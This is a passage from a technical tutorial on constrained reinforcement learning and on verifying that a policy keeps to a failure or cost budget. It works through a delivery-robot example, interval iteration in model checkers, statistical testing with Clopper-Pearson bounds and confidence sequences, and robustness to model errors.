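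A stricter count adds up only the excesses, which gives 4.09 points per pair. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) proves that a multiplier-based method can keep both regret and violations, counted this way, to order $K^{0.93}$. The share of episodes in which the system exceeds the budget by more than a given amount therefore shrinks toward zero, but slowly, since halving the guaranteed average violation takes $2^{14}$, or about 16,000, times as many episodes. Later methods of this type have improved the rate.

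The strictest requirement allows no violation in any episode. A robot that has never driven can't meet it, because it has no data on which actions are safe. The first algorithm to combine zero violation with regret that grows more slowly than $K$ appeared in 2021. It requires the designer to supply a policy whose expected cost is below the budget, similar to Chow and colleagues' baseline.

*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives an algorithm that returns to the baseline whenever it can't establish with confidence that another policy is safe. In the simplest case, where each episode consists of one decision, the regret from episodes that use the baseline grows with the logarithm of $K$ and with $1/\xi^2$, where $\xi$ here is the baseline's safety margin. The rest of the regret grows roughly as $\sqrt K$. With "always careful" as the baseline, a 5%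 budget leaves a margin of 4.01 percentage points and a 1.5% budget leaves only 0.51, so tightening the budget from 5% to 1.5% would make the regret from baseline episodes about 60 times as large.

Some dependence on the margin is unavoidable. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) constructs two models, each with one state and one constraint. If an algorithm keeps its total violation over $K$ episodes below order $\sqrt K$ in the first, its regret in the second is probably at least of order $\sqrt K$ divided by the margin. The two models are so similar that an algorithm that keeps violations this low in the first must be slow to exploit the second.

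*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also starts from policies that are known to be safe and extends this set as it learns. With high probability, every policy it uses during learning stays within the budget. Its performance guarantee covers only policies that the algorithm can reach through a continuous path of safe ones. This doesn't limit it for the basic robot, since every probability of going fast between 0 and 0.153 is safe. In another model, the algorithm couldn't reach a better policy that lay beyond a range of unsafe ones.

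### Why unbounded episodes are harder

If an episode has at most $H$ steps, a policy can exceed the budget by at most $H$ times the highest cost per step. Without a step limit, a policy's expected cost can be infinite. For example, battery use can grow without bound if the robot drives in circles, although a failure probability can't exceed 1.

Small errors in the model also matter more when episodes are long. If the true failure probability of a careful step is 0.0015 instead of 0.001, the failure probability of "always careful" rises from 0.99% to 1.48%. In the earlier task that lasts 500 steps on average, the same error raises the failure probability from 50% to 60%.

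Algorithms that allow no constraint violations need a cautious estimate of each policy's cost, which is the highest cost under any model that fits the data. Until the data rule out that an action keeps the robot in the same place forever, the cautious estimate of the action's battery use is infinite. The system can then try the action only as a small part of an otherwise safe policy, so it learns slowly.

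The methods for unbounded episodes may also fail to keep a whole episode within the budget. Cohen and colleagues' 2020 algorithm avoids endless episodes by changing its policy partway through. An episode may then follow several policies, and although each is within the budget when the robot follows it from the beginning, the combination may not be. The intervals in the 2021 method don't solve this, because one episode may contain several intervals, and a limit on each doesn't limit the episode's total.

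No published algorithm for constrained shortest-path problems appears to bound both regret and violations when episodes have no maximum length. The closest recent result, by Wagner and colleagues, covers only the final policy. Their algorithm maximises the probability of reaching a target while keeping the probability of failure within a limit. It needs roughly $B/\varepsilon^2$ simulator samples for each state-action pair, where $B$ is the transient time, and the designer has to know an upper bound on $B$. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can do much better.

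For the robot, $B = 9.90$ and an error of one percentage point give about 99,000 samples per action, before constants and logarithms. The policy may exceed the limit by $\varepsilon$, so a 5% limit could result in 6% failures. The designer can compensate by setting the limit to 4%. The result doesn't cover minimising the expected number of steps, because its objective, like its constraint, is a probability. It also doesn't limit failures during training if the robot learns by driving.

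For failure budgets, the designer can work around the gap conservatively by imposing a limit of $H$ steps, adding the remaining time to the state, and counting every unfinished episode as a failure. The true failure probability is then never higher than the counted one, whatever the robot does after step $H$, so an algorithm with zero violation for fixed-length episodes also keeps the true failure probability within budget. With $H = 65$, "always careful" leaves 0.1% of episodes unfinished and its counted failure probability is 1.09%, still far below 5%. However, the model now has 65 working states instead of one. This method can't bound battery use, because a robot that is still driving after step 65 can go on using charge indefinitely.

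## Testing whether a policy keeps to its budget

A finished policy still needs to be tested, because rounding its probabilities or stopping the solver too early can leave it over budget, and a learned policy may never have been within the budget. The test can be exact if the designer knows the model, but sampled episodes alone can only support a conclusion at some level of confidence.

### Solving for the policy's totals

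The earlier formula for a fixed policy's total costs also gives its failure probabilities. If $b(s)$ is the probability that the next step from working state $s$ ends in failure, and $Q$ is again the matrix of transition probabilities among working states, they are

$$f = (I-Q)^{-1}b.$$

The designer first has to leave out any working states in which the policy would stay forever. Their failure probability is zero.

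The robot's optimal policy goes fast with probability $0.9/5.9 = 0.1525$ at every step. If a programmer rounds this up to 0.153, the policy fails in 5.007% of episodes and is over budget. Rounding down to 0.152 gives 4.99%.

### Why small changes are a poor reason to stop

For large models, solvers often repeat the update $f \leftarrow b + Qf$, starting from $f = 0$, instead of computing the inverse. After $n$ rounds, $f$ is the probability of failing within $n$ steps, so it rises towards the true value. Many programs stop when a round changes $f$ by less than some tolerance, but the remaining changes may still add up to more than that tolerance.

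In the earlier task, each step finishes with probability 0.001 and fails with probability 0.001. The first round raises $f$ from 0 to 0.001. With a tolerance of 0.001, the program stops there and reports a failure probability of 0.1%, although half of all episodes fail. The remaining error in this task is always 499 times the last change in $f$.

*Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs* (Haddad and Monmege, 2016) shows the problem in PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker (a program that calculates probabilities and expected costs in such models). In the example, a process starts in the middle of a chain of 21 states. It moves left or right with equal probability, and each later step takes it either one state further out or back to the middle. By symmetry, it reaches the left end with probability 0.5. With a tolerance of 0.001, PRISM stopped after 10 rounds and reported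 0.00098. When it tested relative changes instead, it stopped after 780 rounds and reported 0.198. It gave no warning in either case.

Errors this large seem to be rare. Baier, Klein and colleagues (2017) tested 294 combinations of standard models and questions in *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker*. Stopping when changes became small gave errors above the tolerance of $10^{-6}$ in 67 of them, but the error exceeded 0.001 in only two. However, they also found a realistic model of an error handler for which the method gave 0.33 instead of 0.69.

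### Bounds from both sides

Haddad and Monmege's remedy, interval iteration, runs the same update on two sequences, one starting at 0 in every working state and the other at 1. The true value always lies between them, so the program can stop when the gap is small enough. In the chain example, it took 10,548 rounds to put the probability between 0.4995 and 0.5005.

For a fixed policy, the gap has a simple meaning. The lower sequence counts episodes that have failed within $n$ steps, and the upper one also counts every episode that is still running. The gap is therefore $\Pr(T > n)$. For "always careful", the bounds are:

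| Rounds | Still running | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.9% | 0.87% | 12.8% |
| 31 | 3.7% | 0.95% | 4.6% |
| 65 | 0.1% | 0.99% | 1.09% |

After 31 rounds the upper bound is below 5%, so the policy keeps to its budget. *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021) applies this rule and accepts a state only if every value in its interval meets the requirement. The upper bound for the robot's optimal policy approaches 5% from above but never reaches it, so this check would never accept that policy.

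Haddad and Monmege also bound the number of rounds in advance, but the bound depends on the smallest transition probability and can be very loose. For "always careful" and a gap of 0.001, the bound is 6,905 rounds, though 65 are enough.

When the program searches for the best or worst of many policies, traps such as free waiting can keep the upper sequence at 1. Haddad and Monmege therefore merge the states of each trap before computing the sequence.

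Other total costs can exceed 1, so they have no obvious upper starting point. For models in which every policy is proper, Baier and colleagues construct one from bounds on the expected number of visits to each state. In the example with the road and the lobby, a step in the lobby ends the episode with probability 0.5, so the robot visits the lobby at most $1/0.5 = 2$ times on average. From the road, the probability that the episode ends within two steps without a return to the road is at least $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, so the robot visits the road at most $1/0.25 = 4$ times on average. The expected length is therefore at most $2 + 4 = 6$, and its true value is 5.

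An upper bound is also easy to check afterwards, using the same kind of inequality as for a Lyapunov function. For "always careful", a bound of 0.01 passes because $0.001 + 0.899 \times 0.01 = 0.00999 < 0.01$. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues developed certificates for such results in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (2025) and extended the model checker Storm to produce them. A separate checker, formally proved correct, verifies each certificate, so the user doesn't have to trust the solver.

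### Several requirements at once

Once a policy is fixed, a designer can check each of its budgets separately. Before a policy is chosen, separate checks can mislead, because each budget may be met by some policy even when no single policy meets them all.

Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2011), in *Quantitative Multi-Objective Verification for Probabilistic Systems*, distinguish three questions about a list of requirements:

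- A verification query asks whether every policy meets them. For the basic robot and a failure budget of 10%, the answer is yes, so even a badly trained policy would pass.
- An achievability query asks whether some policy meets them all.
- A numerical query asks for the best value of one total when the others have limits, which is the constrained problem of the earlier sections.

*Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* had already shown how to answer such questions for the probabilities of reaching several sets of absorbing states. Its method removes every state from which no target is reachable, then solves a linear program over expected visits. Forejt and colleagues added expected total costs and rewards. They had to exclude models in which a required reward can grow without limit, because in such a model a policy could meet any minimum by entering a rewarding loop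 with a tiny probability.

Current tools mostly use a faster method, described in *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker, 2012). It combines the totals into one weighted sum, minimises or maximises that sum by value iteration, and repeats with other weights. Each round yields one point on the trade-off curve and a line that no policy can cross. The method was up to 150 times as fast as linear programming and handled models more than ten times as large.

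In PRISM, the robot's problem is one line:

```
multi(R{"time"}min=? [ C ], P<=0.05 [ F "failure" ])
```

In one example, the goal is to find the smallest expected total time among policies that reach a failure state with probability at most 0.05. The exact answer is 5.9 steps. But according to PRISM's *Multi-objective properties* page, interval iteration, which gives guaranteed bounds, isn't available for these queries. In a comparison in *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024), PRISM, Storm and a third tool, EPMC, gave inconsistent answers to 12 of 46 achievability queries. A sensible precaution is to hold the returned policy fixed and recalculate each of its totals with guaranteed bounds.

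### Testing with sampled episodes

Without a model, the designer can run the policy and count failures. If the policy fails with probability $p$, then $n$ independent episodes all succeed with probability $(1-p)^n$, which is 4.8% for $p = 5\%$ and $n = 59$. A policy with a failure probability of 5% or more would therefore get through 59 episodes without a failure less than 5% of the time, so 59 such episodes support a failure probability below 5% at 95% confidence. Supporting one below 0.1% at the same confidence takes 2,995 episodes without a failure. As a rule of thumb, $n$ episodes without a failure support an upper limit of $3/n$ on the failure probability.

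Good policies often fail this strict test. "Always careful" gets through 59 episodes without a failure only 56% of the time. A longer test can allow a few failures and still give 95% confidence. With 124 episodes and at most two failures allowed, "always careful" passes 87% of the time.

These numbers come from the Clopper-Pearson method, which uses exact binomial probabilities. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) recommends this method and warns against the interval found in most textbooks, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. After 59 episodes without a failure, the textbook interval runs from 0 to 0, which wrongly rules out failure.

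The tester must fix the number of episodes in advance. Suppose a tester runs 59 episodes and passes the policy if none fail. If the policy doesn't pass, the tester extends the test to 93 episodes and allows one failure, and then to 124 and allows two. Each test alone has 95% confidence, but a policy that fails in exactly 5% of episodes passes at least one of them 9.3% of the time. If the tester kept extending the test this way, the policy would be certain to pass eventually. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues found this mistake in most earlier work on learning guaranteed bounds from samples (*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, 2026). They replace the separate intervals with confidence sequences, whose guarantee covers all sample sizes at once, so a tester can look at the results after every episode and stop at any time.

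When failures are very rare, estimating their probability by counting them takes too many episodes. Rare-event simulation methods make failures more frequent and correct the estimate for this, but the estimate can still be wrong. In the 2024 tool comparison, one such tool estimated a probability of $9 \times 10^{-8}$ as about $10^{-8}$, and its 95% confidence intervals excluded the true value even after 30 minutes of running.

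### Leaving a margin

No valid test can show that the robot's optimal policy fails in fewer than 5% of episodes, because it fails in exactly 5%. More episodes don't help, since the test must reject such a policy 95% of the time, whatever its length. A policy slightly below the budget can pass, but only after a very long test:

| True failure probability | Episodes for a 90% chance of passing |
|---|---|
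| 0.99% | 153 |
| 3% | about 860 |
| 4% | about 3,800 |
| 4.5% | about 16,000 |
| 5% | no number is enough |

The designer should therefore solve the problem with a smaller budget than the one they need to demonstrate. For the robot, each percentage point of margin adds one step to the average delivery. Designing for 3% instead of 4% raises the average from 6.9 to 7.9 steps and cuts the test to less than a quarter of its length. The larger margin is worthwhile if test episodes are expensive and the robot will make few deliveries.

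Budgets on time or energy are harder to test, because one very long episode can outweigh thousands of short ones. Suppose each careful step has a one-in-a-million chance of dropping the robot into a ditch where its motors run forever. The expected energy use is then infinite, but there is a 91% chance that the robot never falls into the ditch in 10,000 episodes of "always careful". Budde and colleagues note that no statistical method can guarantee an interval for the average of an unbounded quantity without further knowledge of the model. Their practical method gives only a lower bound, so it can show that a policy exceeds its budget but not that it keeps to it.

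If an episode's cost can't exceed $b$, then $n$ episodes give a 95% upper confidence limit on the expected cost of at most the observed average plus $b\sqrt{1.5/n}$. With 1,000 episodes of at most 200 steps each, the added margin is at most 7.7 steps, so a policy that averages 10 steps in the test could need a budget of nearly 18 to pass.

### Episodes that the test cuts off

If a simulator's time limit isn't part of the real task, the test misses failures that would happen after the limit. With a limit of 20 steps, 12% of episodes under the "always careful" policy are unfinished. The test therefore records failures in 0.87% of episodes, while the true figure is 0.99%.

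Leaving out the unfinished episodes gives the right answer here because the risk per step never changes, but it doesn't in general. If the only danger is a bridge that the robot reaches after step 20, every episode that finishes earlier is a success, so the measured failure rate is zero.

A safer method is to calculate the failure rate twice, counting unfinished episodes first as successes and then as failures. The true value lies between the two results, apart from sampling error. For "always careful" with a limit of 20 steps, the two rates are 0.87% and 12.8%, the same as the bounds after 20 rounds of interval iteration. The upper rate is above 5%, so this test can't show that the policy keeps to its budget, however many episodes it includes. With a limit of 65 steps, the upper rate is 1.09%. If 1,000 such episodes include 10 failures and one unfinished episode, the designer counts 11 failures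 and can report a failure probability below 1.9% at 95% confidence.

### Errors in the model

An exact calculation is only as good as the transition probabilities. Suppose a careful step really fails with probability 0.002 instead of 0.001, and stays in the working state with probability 0.898 instead of 0.899. The policy computed for a 5% budget makes careful moves on 84.7% of its steps, so its failure probability becomes

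$$\frac{0.153 \times 0.05 + 0.847 \times 0.002}{0.153 \times 0.55 + 0.847 \times 0.102} = 5.5\%.$$

An error of one in a thousand per step uses up more than ten times as much of the margin as rounding did. The designer would need more than 13,000 careful steps to tell 0.001 from 0.002 reliably.

One protection is to plan for the worst plausible model. *IntervalMDP.jl* (2024) is a software package for models that specify only an interval for each transition probability. If the failure probability of a careful step could be as high as 0.002, the robot should go fast with probability 0.121 instead of 0.153. It then meets the 5% budget even in the worst case, but takes 6.4 steps instead of 5.9.

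Kueffner and colleagues calculate such intervals from samples, but they assume the designer knows which transitions are possible. Without this knowledge, or a lower bound on the probability of every possible transition, no finite sample can rule out a rare transition. Samples also describe only the conditions under which they were collected, so 59 clean episodes on dry roads are no evidence of how the policy behaves on ice.

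### What a satisfied budget leaves open

A budget limits only the average cost, so it limits the cost of single episodes weakly. If the average is at most $d$, at most a fraction $d/x$ of episodes can cost $x$ or more. A designer who cares about very costly episodes should limit their probability directly. Storm, for example, supports requirements on the probability of reaching a goal before a cost exceeds a given amount.

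The budget also applies to one episode at a time. A fleet that makes 100 independent deliveries a day, each with a failure probability of 5%, will have at least one failure on 99.4% of days. If failures share a cause, the same 5% average could mean that all deliveries fail on one day in twenty and none fail on the others.

Finally, the budget limits the failure probability measured from the start of the episode, and the risk may be much higher later on. Suppose 10% of episodes lead to an icy bridge, where the robot fails with probability 0.4. The bridge adds only 4 percentage points to the overall failure probability, so the policy can still be within a 5% budget, but the risk that matters to anyone near the robot at the bridge is 40%. The linear system at the start of this section gives the failure probability from every working state, so a designer can find such states before the robot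 is deployed. A separate limit on the failure probability from each state would rule out such high risks, but there may be no policy that meets it if the robot can end up on the bridge by chance.
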